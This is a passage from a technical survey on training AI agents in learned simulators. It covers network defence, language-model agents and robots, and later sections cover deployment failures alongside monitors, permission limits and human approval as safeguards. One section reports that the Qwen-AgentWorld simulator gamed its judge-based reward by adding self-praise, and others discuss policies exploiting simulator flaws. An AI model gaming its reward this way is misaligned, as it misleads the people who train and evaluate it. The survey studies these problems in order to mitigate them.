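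These methods work best when the errors come from a lack of data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that in unfamiliar situations a model's error usually rises with its estimated uncertainty, but that a policy performs worse when the estimate is inaccurate. Training can make the estimate less accurate. Developers normally check a model's confidence on held-out data from the old policy, but *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that this check may no longer apply to a new policy, which goes to the states the model predicts will be useful. The survey recommends repeating the check after each policy update and deciding in advance how to respond to low confidence, such as by shortening the simulated run or requesting more data.

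*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats training the simulator as a game, rather than relying on the model's confidence. An opponent searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the simulator learns to reduce that gap. In principle this can expose an error shared by every model in an ensemble. But the method needs a source for the real value. If the log contains no fourth restart, there is no evidence that the simulator is wrong about one until an agent tries it on the live server.

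## How well do policies trained in simulators work in the real environment?

The sim-to-real gap doesn't show whether a policy or a simulator is worth using. To decide whether to deploy a policy, a developer needs to know how the system would perform without it. The decision to build a simulator depends on how well the agent would have performed if trained in the live system. Few studies report this result, because researchers usually build a simulator when live training would take too long.

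The "real" environment also varies between studies. GAP's and CyGIL's agents did well on virtual machines, but their tasks needed only a short plan. Other researchers have tested agents on systems that run for hours under changing load, on live web search and on physical robots.

### Managing requests on a service mesh

A service mesh is a group of small programs that call one another over a network to answer users' requests. Shahab Samani and Stadler (2023), in *A Framework for dynamically meeting performance objectives on a service mesh*, trained an agent to manage one. In three of their four scenarios, the agent chose how to split the requests between two processing programs and how many requests to turn away. In the fourth, it chose the split and the number of processor cores for each program. A typical goal was to answer as many requests as possible while keeping response times below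 a limit. The live system was ten servers in a laboratory, which ran real service software but received artificial requests.

The researchers built the simulator from measurements of this testbed. For the first three scenarios, they ran the services for five days under randomly changing load and recorded about 45,000 samples. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict response time from the load and the agent's settings. Its predictions were off by about 10% on average.

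Shahab Samani and Stadler estimate that tuning and training the agent on the testbed would have taken 2,499 hours, or more than three months. In the simulator it took about one hour. They say the model needs 28 hours of measurements, which makes the whole process about 86 times as fast as training on the testbed. With the full five days of measurements, it would have been about 20 times as fast.

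The agent's score is its reward divided by the best reward available, so 1 is optimal. Under the kind of load it had trained on, the agent scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in the simulator and between 0.81 and 0.85 on the testbed. Under a load that rose and fell smoothly, which it hadn't seen in training, it scored between 0.80 and 0.91 on the testbed, with a reported average drop of 0.11 from the simulator.

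That drop doesn't measure how much performance was lost by training in a simulator, because nobody spent 2,499 hours training an agent on the testbed for comparison. The "best reward available" also came from the simulator, so a score of 1 means doing as well as the simulator predicts is possible.

Two features of this problem make it unusually easy to simulate. First, in the measurements, the response time in one step did not depend on the response time in the step before. The simulator could therefore predict each step from the current load and settings alone, the agent only had to maximize its immediate reward, and prediction errors did not carry over to later steps. Second, the researchers restricted the agent to settings under which the measured response times had been stable. This kept it out of overloaded conditions, where a predicted average would mean little. Neither feature would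 help with the example server, which has a hidden counter.

### Defending a network with false alarms

The network in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* was harder to simulate. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defending agents in a simulator and tested them on an emulated network of 37 virtual machines, in 134 two-hour episodes. They modeled the network from inventory data, such as user accounts and network interfaces, reported by software on each machine. This data didn't include what an attacker could do, so the researchers wrote those rules themselves and assumed that every machine had a vulnerability. The agents trained for 2 million simulated steps, with varied attackers, entry points and network layouts.

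The agent receives alerts and can respond by shutting down a machine or cutting it off from other parts of the network. Its score, called the return, starts at zero. The agent loses points for damage at every step that the attacker controls a machine, and for disruption at every step that a machine is shut down or cut off. One agent trained in a simulator where every alert was true, and another trained with a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of a missed one for each event it could observe.

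In the emulated network, a "guided" attacker took the fastest route to one target, while an "exploratory" attacker moved through the network more widely. In some episodes, simulated employees also sent emails, opened files and set off false alerts. The table gives average results for the episodes with these employees. The handwritten rule acts against any machine that has an alert.

| Defender | Exploratory: damage | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: return | Guided: damage | Guided: disruption | Guided: return |
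|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | −10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | −2,883 |
| Handwritten rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | −12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | −9,525 |
| Trained without false alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | −14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | −13,205 |
| Trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | −8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | −5,812 |
| Human operators | 1,806 | 1,069 | −2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | −2,956 |

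The agent trained without false alerts halved the damage from the guided attacker, which saved 1,448 points, but it caused 11,770 points of disruption. In its simulator an alert always meant an attack, so a quick shutdown was usually the right response. In the emulated network with users, the false alert rate averaged 3.3% per step for each kind of event. With a step every 30 seconds, that is about eight false alerts of each kind in two hours. The agent also had no action for turning a machine back on, so it kept losing points for an early mistake until the episode ended.

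Doing nothing scored better than both trained agents against the guided attacker, with or without users, because this attacker took over few valuable machines and left little damage to prevent. With users present, the agent trained with false alerts prevented 1,228 points of damage but lost 4,157 points doing so. Damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for this agent to break even with doing nothing. The human operators also did slightly worse than doing nothing here.

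The exploratory attacker did nearly four times as much damage, so there was more to gain by acting. The agent trained with false alerts scored 2,278 points higher than doing nothing. However, its returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745, and each condition had only about eight episodes, so this difference could be due to chance.

The human operators did far better than any agent against the exploratory attacker, mainly because they ignored most false alerts. However, their average of −2,875 comes from only two people, who scored −3,133 and −2,617. The other three participants faced the guided attacker. The operators could also read the details of each alert on a monitoring dashboard, whereas the agents received alerts sorted into a small number of types. Some of the humans' advantage may therefore come from better information.

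A small change to the simulator, adding false alerts at a rate of 1%, made the reinforcement learning agent better than the handwritten rule instead of worse. This held in all four combinations of attacker and users. The 1% rate was well below the real rate with users, but it was enough to make the agent more cautious. The agent was still far less cautious than the people were.

The simulator was wrong in other ways too. It let defenders shut the attacker out completely, but in the emulated network no defender could see or stop what happened on the attacker's first machine, because somebody had forgotten to install monitoring software there. The simulator also assumed that every defensive action succeeds, but some commands in the emulated network never took effect. Nyberg and colleagues found another problem only because they had included a defender that does nothing. The attacker had malfunctioned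 and done nothing for several rounds, and the researchers had been crediting the trained agents with stopping it.

### Training language-model agents in Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen Team trained the simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* on records of more than 10 million interactions with real environments. They first trained it to predict the environments' responses and included specialist material on subjects such as law and medicine. They then used about 7,000 worked examples to train it to reason before predicting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for predictions that another language model judged close to the real response. Fixed rules determined a tenth of this reward, partly because the simulator had learned to raise its score by adding praise for itself, such as a claim that an operation had succeeded with every field correct.

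The Qwen Team then trained separate agents in the finished simulator and tested them on benchmarks outside it. The table shows the results for agents with 35 billion parameters. A dash marks a result the team did not report.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training in the simulator | With control instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 | – |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 | – |
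| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch | 34.0 | – | 50.3 |

Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench test the work of a digital assistant, such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files. The team expanded a small pool of real traces into 4,000 simulated environments of this kind, which were not in Qwen-AgentWorld's training data. A more accurate simulator helped here. The general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus had scored about eight points lower than Qwen-AgentWorld as a simulator on AgentWorldBench. When Qwen3.6-Plus simulated the environments instead, the agent reached only 66.7 on Claw-Eval and 47.8 on QwenClawBench.

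Tool Decathlon and MCPMark require an agent to use many software tools in sequence. Ordinary training in the simulator did not improve the Tool Decathlon score, and the drop from 32.4 to 31.5 is probably noise. The Qwen Team attributes this to the simulator having too little information about each environment to respond faithfully. The control instructions, written from real traces, specified how the simulator should respond at each turn and what final state would count as success. They also required it to make the agent's work harder, for example by returning temporary errors, splitting results over several pages or letting part of a batch operation fail.

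With these instructions, the agent improved on both benchmarks. But the instructions both supply facts and add difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement. On MCPMark, the agent's success rate rose from 28.6% to 47.6% on database tasks, but stayed at 17.4% on GitHub tasks and at zero on one set of browser tasks.

### How an inaccurate simulator can train better than the real environment

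WideSearch asks an agent to fill in tables with information from the web. Its score combines how many of the agent's entries are right with how many of the required entries it finds. To train agents for this task, the Qwen Team created 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029 with real brands but phones that don't exist. Qwen-AgentWorld simulated the search engine. An agent trained only in these worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on the real web, and a much larger agent, with 397 billion parameters, improved from 70.1 to 74.0.

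Over the first 60 training steps, the version of the smaller agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6%, compared with 50.3% for the version trained in the simulator.

Web search was the area where Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions were worst. In this experiment, it was instructed to leave complete answers out of the short extracts under each search result, rather than imitate a real search engine, so that the agent had to open the pages. During training, the number of pages the agent opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0. For the agent trained with the live search engine, it fell from 2.5 to 1.5, because real extracts often contained enough to answer its questions. That agent had correctly learned how its search engine behaved, but this prepared it poorly for filling in large tables.

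The invented facts also removed the shortcut of answering from memory without searching. An agent can sometimes do this when it practises on real questions, but not when the questions are about a phone that doesn't exist.

A training method used by Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, helps to explain why a harder environment can teach more. The agent attempts the same task K times, and the method compares each attempt's reward rₖ with the others:

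Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if Aₖ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the agent learns nothing from that task.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 8% for a task that the agent gets right 99% of the time, and over 99% for one that it gets right half the time. A live system that mostly runs smoothly therefore gives a competent agent few chances to improve. A simulator can give it many more by producing difficulties that are rare in reality.

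This works only if the right response to the difficulty is the same in the simulator and the real environment. For the server whose restarts are less reliable under heavy load, a simulator could make heavy load ten times as common as it really is, and an agent that can see the load would still correctly learn to wait for light load. The error changes how often the agent has to wait, but waiting is still the best response. If a simulator of the server with the hidden counter made every third restart fail instead of every fourth, however, the error would change which action is best. The agent would learn to update after every second restart, which earns only two-thirds as much on the real server as the best policy.

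Opening more pages helps on WideSearch, which doesn't penalize it. But for a company that pays for every page its agent reads, the agent trained with the live search engine might be the better choice.

The comparison with live training is also less conclusive than the two percentages make it look. It covers only the beginning of training, and the live agent might have caught up later. The agents must have practised on different questions, because a real search engine has no pages about fictional facts. And the team could have shortened the real search engine's extracts before passing them to the agent, but did not try this. The result is good evidence that changing the training environment helps, but weaker evidence that the environment has to be a simulation.

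In another experiment, the Qwen Team used no simulator and trained an agent only to predict how environments respond, without letting it act in any. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, a gain of 12.8 points, compared with 16.3 for training in the fictional worlds. Its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score rose from 33.3 to 39.6. The agent often wrote down what it expected to happen before it acted, and the share of these predictions that were correct rose from 70% to 78%. Developers with a large collection of traces may therefore have a serious alternative to building a simulator, which is to train the agent directly on the traces.

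### Robots trained in generated video

Independent evidence comes from robotics. Sharma and colleagues trained a policy for a robot arm in a video model that had learned from recordings of many kinds of robots. They used GPT-4o to classify whether the robot in the generated video had completed its task. They then tested the policy on real robots at AutoEval, a public testing service, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks.

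They compared it with three other policies. The first was the starting policy, which had learned only by imitating recorded human demonstrations. The second had continued to learn by imitation, from both demonstrations and successful attempts from the video model. The third had trained by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of the same type of robot.

| Task | Imitation only | Imitation with simulated successes | Hand-built simulator | Video model |
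|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 29% | 29% | 45% | 68% |

The hand-built simulator had an advantage because its training tasks included replicas of the four test scenes and the video model's did not. Training in it still gave worse results on three of the four tasks. Part of the reason may be the reward. The starting policy rarely completed any task in SIMPLER except closing the drawer, so nearly all attempts in a group failed and the agent had nothing to learn from. The researchers had to give partial credit for progress rather than reward only completed tasks. The table therefore compares each simulator combined with its reward, and doesn't isolate the effect of more realistic images or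 physics.

The policy improved on the real robot despite visible flaws in the generated video. Training a policy to imitate the video model's successful attempts barely helped on average, although it used as many simulated steps as the policy trained by reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues suggest that imitation may copy the model's mistakes, including attempts that GPT-4o wrongly counted as successes.

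Training a policy further for a particular scene can greatly improve it on one task but make it worse at others. The researchers trained the original policy further in the video model, starting from only the first camera image and the instructions for each of the four tests. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at the other tasks. They also updated the video model with about 100 real attempts at each task, and a policy trained in the updated model closed the drawer 95% of the time.

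A person can also choose the actions in the simulator. For *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) recorded about 600 episodes of a real robot handling objects for each of six tasks, which took one person about six hours per task. They trained a video model on each task's episodes. An operator then controlled the simulated robot as if it were real and recorded 100 demonstrations, which a policy learned to imitate.

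On real robots, a type of policy called Diffusion Policy scored 87.9% on average after learning from simulated demonstrations and 90.3% after learning from the same number of real ones. Another type, ACT, scored 76.2% with simulated demonstrations and 73.6% with real ones. These differences are too small to mean much, because each policy had only ten real attempts per task. But a third type, π0.5, scored 73.1% with simulated demonstrations and 88.8% with real ones, so simulated demonstrations didn't always work as well as real ones.

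This approach leaves less room for model exploitation than reinforcement learning, because the policy copies an operator who is trying to do the task properly instead of searching for whatever earns the most points in the simulator. But the approach still needs someone who can perform the task, and the policy can't discover a better way of doing it.

### Using a simulator only to compare policies

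Some researchers use video models only to rank policies, which a simulator can do correctly even if its scores are wrong.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that a video model ranked policies in the right order but misjudged how well they performed. It rated policies too low when their actions were like those in its training data and too high when their actions were unfamiliar. The "real" environment in this comparison was a conventional simulator. Training a policy in this video model would risk model exploitation, because the policy could learn to favor the unfamiliar actions that the model overrates.

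The later version, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), compared policies' success rates in the simulator with their success rates on real robots. The correlation was 0.78, according to Papernotes' summary of *WorldGym*. The simulator also preserved the ranking of policies across different versions, sizes and stages of training. It needs only one real camera image to start each attempt.

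*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats one of WorldGym's tests with three policies and 17 tasks. It reports a correlation for each policy and another for all 51 policy-task pairs together. The combined correlation depends both on how well the simulator predicts which tasks are easy and on how well it predicts which policies are good. A simulator that scored all three policies equally on each task could still have a high combined correlation if it was right about which tasks were easy, but it would not help in choosing a policy.

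Wang, Syed and colleagues looked at four tasks separately, testing four types of policy, at several stages of training, from 20 starting positions in the video model and on the real robot. The correlation between scores in the video model and on the robot was between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the task. On three of the tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the video model. The starting positions came from the range that the video model had trained on, which probably raised the correlation.

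*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compares eight general-purpose robot policies over 4,188 simulated attempts and reports an even higher figure. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots, and the rank correlation was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of eight policies would give a rank correlation of 0.976, so the simulator ranked them almost exactly as the leaderboard did.

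High correlations are easier to get when the policies differ widely. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of s, and the simulator's errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of e. The correlation between simulated and real scores is then

r = s / √(s² + e²).

If e is 0.10 and the policies range from poor to excellent, with s = 0.30, the correlation is 0.95. If the developer uses the same simulator to choose among nearly equal finalists, with s = 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.45. Including policies from early in training, as Wang, Syed and colleagues did, increases s. Their simulator is therefore more reliable for discarding weak policies than for choosing between the two best. They also recommend it for cases where one policy does substantially better than another.

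The policies in their comparison had also learned from real demonstrations, so they had no opportunity to exploit the simulator. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator that ranked earlier policies correctly may still misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or takes advantage of a flaw. This warning applies to some of the results in *World-Gymnast*, where Sharma and colleagues trained three more versions of their policy with extra objects in the scene, new instructions or additional tasks. These scored between 78% and 81%, compared with 74% for the main version, but only in the video model where all of them had trained. Tests on the robot are needed to show whether they are really better.

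## What can go wrong after deployment, and what limits the damage?

Some differences between a simulator and the live system affect an agent from its first day, while others appear only after weeks of use. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these differences by the part of the decision process in which they occur: the observations, the actions, the transitions or the rewards. Robotics researchers already used this division, and the paper applies it to agents built on language models and other large pretrained models. The division helps operators because each kind of difference has its own early signs and remedy.

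### Requests in another language

Suppose a weather tool accepts city names only in English, and a user asks about Beijing in Chinese. The agent may choose the right tool but copy the city's name in Chinese characters, so the call fails. Liu and colleagues count this as a difference in observations, because the agent learned mostly from English requests and now receives others. They give these error rates for tool calls, taken from an earlier study called *Lost in Execution*:

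| Model | English requests | Chinese requests | Igbo requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 19.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the table also shows that testing in the wrong conditions can mislead a developer choosing a model. GPT-5 was second worst with English requests and best with Chinese ones. Unfamiliarity with the language can't fully explain the errors, because every model made fewer in Igbo than in Chinese, even though Igbo is much rarer in training data.

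*AgentRobustBench* tested milder changes to the observations, such as typing errors and reworded requests, on 21 models. No model lost as much as five percentage points of accuracy on average, so a developer who tested only for typing errors would have missed the language problem.

An operator would first see rejected calls or empty search results from users of one language. The overall error rate might barely change. If 5% of requests were in Chinese, Qwen3-Next's overall rate would rise only from 5.5% to about 7.6%, so the operator has to break down error rates by language.

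Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* that training on examples of correct calls greatly reduced the problem, and that reinforcement learning added little. The training works for the languages and tools the examples cover. A program can also check each call against the tool's description before sending it, but the description may be wrong. *AgentRobustBench* documents a log-search tool whose description gave "1h ago" as the default time. Agents sent exactly that text, and the tool rejected it.

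### Duplicate tools, missing replies and hidden prices

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, and the live system may not offer the same tools as the simulator. *AgentRobustBench* cites a case in which two servers each offered a tool with the same name, and the software that connected the agent to them froze. The operator would see the agent stop without an error message. A check for duplicate names at start-up prevents this, but it doesn't help an agent choose between differently named tools that do nearly the same thing. In another case, a model kept picking the wrong one of nine similar database tools until the developers added notes on when not to use each. Adding duplicate or similar tools to the benchmark's tasks lowered most models' accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

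The live system's transitions differ from the simulator's when a tool that always responded in the simulator fails to respond in the live system. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool. The first sign would be a task that had neither finished nor failed. A time limit ends the wait, but the agent then has to decide what to do without a response.

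The benchmark tests this by returning an error, such as a timeout, after the agent's first call. The agent gets credit if it makes the correct call on its next turn. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. One small model failed 808 of these tests. In 380 of them it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later, and in the other 428 it made a wrong call. The researchers then trained the same base model on altered requests, tool lists and descriptions, a form of domain randomization. Failures fell to 702, although the training included no temporary errors. The new model made no second call in only 240 tests, but its wrong calls rose slightly, to 462.

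A more persistent agent is not always better. It can safely repeat a search that times out, but repeating a payment could pay twice, because the money may already have moved and only the confirmation may be missing. If the bank's system supports it, the operator can give every payment a unique number that lets the bank recognize a repeat.

The rewards differ when the training score leaves out something that matters in the live system. Liu and colleagues argue that agents trained for accuracy tend to ignore delay and price. In some of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks for a cheap option, and one tool's name suggests a low price but its description gives a higher one. Models often chose by the name. Tasks of this kind caused the largest drop, about 40 points on average. Because the prices appear as text in the tool descriptions, this could also be called a difference in observations. An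 operator would see successful tasks and a growing bill. A spending limit caps the bill but also blocks expensive tasks that are worth the money.

Most of the models in the benchmark were small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current agents may not show drops of the same size. Within that range, however, larger models did not consistently handle errors or misleading prices better.

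### Testing in a replica first

An operator can find many of these differences before deployment by running the policy in an emulator. The CSLE platform builds its emulator from a configuration file that lists the target network's machines, services and connections. Each machine becomes a container running the listed software, and the platform controls the capacity, delay and packet loss of every link. Artificial users arrive at random, stay for a random time and move between services. Scripted attackers choose from a fixed list of actions.

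Hammar used the replica to estimate some of the simulator's parameters. In one task, the agent decides when to block network traffic, and it sees only counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. Hammar recorded these counts every 30 seconds, collected 21,000 samples, and calculated how often each count occurs in normal operation and during an intrusion. The simulator draws its counts from these frequencies. The two sets of counts overlap, so a busy period can look like an attack. Hammar chose other parameters directly, such as the 1% chance that an intrusion starts at any given step.

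During training, Hammar repeatedly ran the current policy in the replica, giving it alerts as they occurred and carrying out its decisions. The policies scored slightly lower in the replica than in the simulator but clearly outperformed fixed rules. Hammar also tried training with a wrong value for the 1% parameter. The simulator's scores then differed noticeably from those in the replica, but the policy's performance in the replica changed little. This result is encouraging but covers only one parameter of one task.

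Testing a policy on the replica can't reveal errors in the replica itself. If the replica's artificial users cause fewer false alerts than real employees do, the simulator reproduces that low rate, and the trained policy then passes a test with the same rate. False alerts caused much of the harm in the network defence study in the previous section, and a replica without them would have hidden the problem. CSLE's default settings for network links are based on measurements of other networks, for which Hammar cites papers from 1997 and 2002. An operator should compare the replica's traffic and alerts with those of the live network before trusting the test.

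For safety and operational reasons, Hammar did not try the policies in a production network. The next stage would be to try them in a small part of the live system, where a mistake affects few people and somebody is watching.

### When the system changes after the snapshot

A policy can pass every test and then fail because someone reconfigures the system. *AgentRobustBench* cites a case where changing one tool's definition crashed Ollama, a program that runs language models.

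Suppose a new software version makes the example server fail at every third restart instead of every fourth. An agent that still updates the server after every third restart now earns 1 + 1 − 5 − 1 = −4 points every four steps. It loses an average of 1 point a step, the same as if it never updated the server.

The operator would first see the server go down at a restart that should have succeeded. A monitoring program can detect this too, if it compares each response with the simulator's prediction. In this case the simulator predicted success with certainty, so one failure proves it wrong. If the monitor then stops the agent, the change causes one failure instead of one in every cycle.

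Random systems are harder to monitor. Suppose the simulator predicts that 95% of restarts succeed, and the monitor stops the agent if four or more restarts fail in a batch of 20. If the prediction is still right, the monitor stops the agent needlessly in about 1.6% of batches. With one batch an hour, that is a false alarm every two or three days. If the true success rate has fallen to 80%, the monitor stops the agent in only 59% of batches. Requiring more failures would reduce false alarms but slow detection.

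Hammar suggests that a similar comparison can measure the simulator's transition error. But CSLE's experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, at which the simulation lemma guarantees little unless that error is tiny, so the comparison is more useful as a warning that the simulator is inaccurate.

An operator can start comparing the simulator's predictions with the live system's responses before the agent controls anything, by using the actions of human operators. A monitor that required text responses to match exactly would raise an alarm at every new timestamp. A policy that has learned to exploit an error in the simulator may set off the alarm early, because the policy depends on a response that the live system won't give.

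Monitoring has two weaknesses that adjusting the alarm threshold can't fix. The alarm comes after the action, so it can limit repeated damage but can't prevent the first harmful action. Stopping the agent can also do harm, for example by leaving the server down after a failed restart. The operator therefore needs a fallback, such as a person on call or a simple routine that restores the service.

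### When users and attackers react

Even if nobody changes the software, users may adapt to the agent, for example by moving their long jobs to avoid its nightly restarts. The operator would see the load shift gradually, with no configuration change to explain it.

In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) model a defender that watches alerts and decides when to recover servers that may be compromised. In their model, the attacker knows everything the defender sees. For a single server and a defender that acts once its suspicion passes a threshold, they prove that the attacker does best to strike while suspicion is low and wait while it is high. The first sign that an attacker has worked out the policy may therefore be a drop in alerts, which can look like good news.

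Their remedy is to keep correcting the model while the agent works. The defender starts with several candidate models and a probability ρ for each. After each observation o, it updates the probability of every candidate θ:

ρₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ ρₜ(θ) P(oₜ₊₁ | θ).

A candidate gains probability if it made the observation likely and loses it otherwise. The defender then draws one candidate according to these probabilities, uses it to simulate a few steps ahead, and chooses an action.

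In one test, the share of legitimate users' traffic that caused a high-priority alert rose from 5% to 30% halfway through. After the change, a fixed rule that blocked the source of every such alert would have blocked 30% of legitimate traffic. Suppose a defender instead had two candidate models, one for each alert rate, and was 99% sure of the first. A high-priority alert from a legitimate user is six times as likely under the second model, so if all the traffic were legitimate, three such alerts in a row would reduce the defender's confidence in the first model to about 31%.

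Hammar and colleagues ran this test in a replica and compared their method with two fixed rules, one for high-priority alerts and one for medium-priority alerts. The high-priority rule blocked less legitimate traffic than the medium-priority rule, but also less attack traffic. Their method blocked less legitimate traffic than the medium-priority rule and more attack traffic than the high-priority rule, but it still blocked some legitimate users and missed some attacks.

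The method's guarantee is narrower than this result suggests. The defender's beliefs about the system are proven to settle on the best-fitting candidate models if the system stays fixed. When the system changed at every step of a simulation, the beliefs never settled. They also take longer to settle when there are more candidates. Settling took about 13 minutes with two candidate models of the system, 30 minutes with 192, and more than three hours when the defender also had to choose among four descriptions of the attacker. If the system changes faster than the beliefs can settle, they are always out of date.

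The best-fitting candidate can also be wrong. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Researchers first took it for ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and many organizations responded accordingly, but it was designed to destroy data. A defender whose candidates were all types of ransomware would have settled on the type most similar to NotPetya. Similarly, if every candidate model of the example server has a fixed failure rate, updating will never reveal the counter.

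Frequent retraining doesn't solve the problem of a reacting opponent either. When the attacker and the defender each kept learning the best response to the other's latest strategy, their strategies cycled and the defender's costs repeatedly rose and fell. Costs were much steadier with the updating method.

### When an action can't be undone

A simulator restores a deleted database at the start of the next episode. The agent loses only the points the designer chose to deduct for the deletion, and it never encounters consequences that would come after the episode ends. In the live system, the operator may not notice a mistake until a colleague needs a missing file or a stranger replies to an email the agent shouldn't have sent.

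One safeguard is to try each action on a copy of the system, as Gao and colleagues do for recovery from cyberattacks. They build a replica of the affected system, which for a cloud service can come from snapshots of its components. A language model proposes several recovery actions and simulates how the recovery might continue after each. The planner rules out any action that can't run in the replica, executes the best remaining one there, and uses the result to plan the next.

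On a network of five servers, this method recovered the system in about 90% of runs. Four leading general-purpose models stayed below 75%, and two earlier agent-based methods, one of which had no replica check, reached between 50% and 65%. Gao and colleagues attribute their higher recovery rate to the checks. But they measured recovery in the same replica they used for the checks, so the experiment can't show how often an action that works in the replica fails in the original system.

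The recovery times Gao and colleagues report leave out the time spent on planning and checking. During a real attack, the intruder may go further while the check runs, and the replica then no longer matches the system. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the attack makes the plan less effective, and that each failed check requires a new proposal and a reset of the replica. A replica of the operator's own machines also can't show what happens outside them, such as what a customer does after receiving an email.

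Limiting an agent's permissions protects the system without relying on any prediction. An agent whose account can't delete backups won't delete them, however wrong its simulator was. This works best for actions the agent never needs. The agent in charge of the example server needs permission to restart it, and that permission also allows the fourth restart.

A finer filter can check each action in context. Liu and colleagues describe "action shielding", in which a separate program blocks or corrects unsafe actions before they run. They point out that the simulated actions may not have all the restrictions of the real tools. People also write the filter's rules, and they can only forbid what they know to be dangerous.

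The operator can require a person's approval for actions that are sometimes necessary but can't be reversed. Reviewing takes time, so the list of these actions has to be short. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 1% need approval, one person can review all 20 carefully. If 30% need approval, the 600 requests would take ten hours even at a minute each, and a tired reviewer will start approving them unread.

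Approval also helps only if the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. A reviewer who is asked to approve the fourth restart, and sees only that the server is "up", has no reason to refuse. The request should include the recent actions, the simulator's prediction and what happened the last few times the action was taken. Where possible, it is better to replace the action with one that can be undone, such as moving files to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. This doesn't work if the data must be removed immediately, for example because it is private.

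### When other people bear the cost

An agent can score well while creating work or losses for people its score leaves out. In Hammar's traffic-blocking task, the defender earns a fixed reward for every step in which it keeps the service running, and gives up that reward when it blocks traffic. The formula has no term for the number of users, so the agent gives up the same reward by blocking traffic at noon, with thousands of people connected, as at three in the morning. In a company, blocking traffic at noon would disrupt more customers and create more work for the staff who answer their calls, though the simplification may be reasonable for an experiment.

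The agent's own performance figures would look normal. The operator would first hear of the problem from the help desk, or from another department whose bills had gone up. To notice it sooner, the operator can track quantities that are not part of the score, such as the number of legitimate users blocked, and pause the agent when one of them passes a limit. But somebody has to think of each quantity in advance, and some of the people affected will never complain, such as a potential customer who goes elsewhere after a failed first visit.

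Once the operator knows about a harm, they can add a penalty for it to the reward. In a simulator like CyGIL, where the scoring is separate from the recorded transitions, this may need no new data, as long as the log contains enough information to calculate the penalty. If the log records only that the agent blocked traffic, and not how many people were connected, the operator first has to measure that on the live system.
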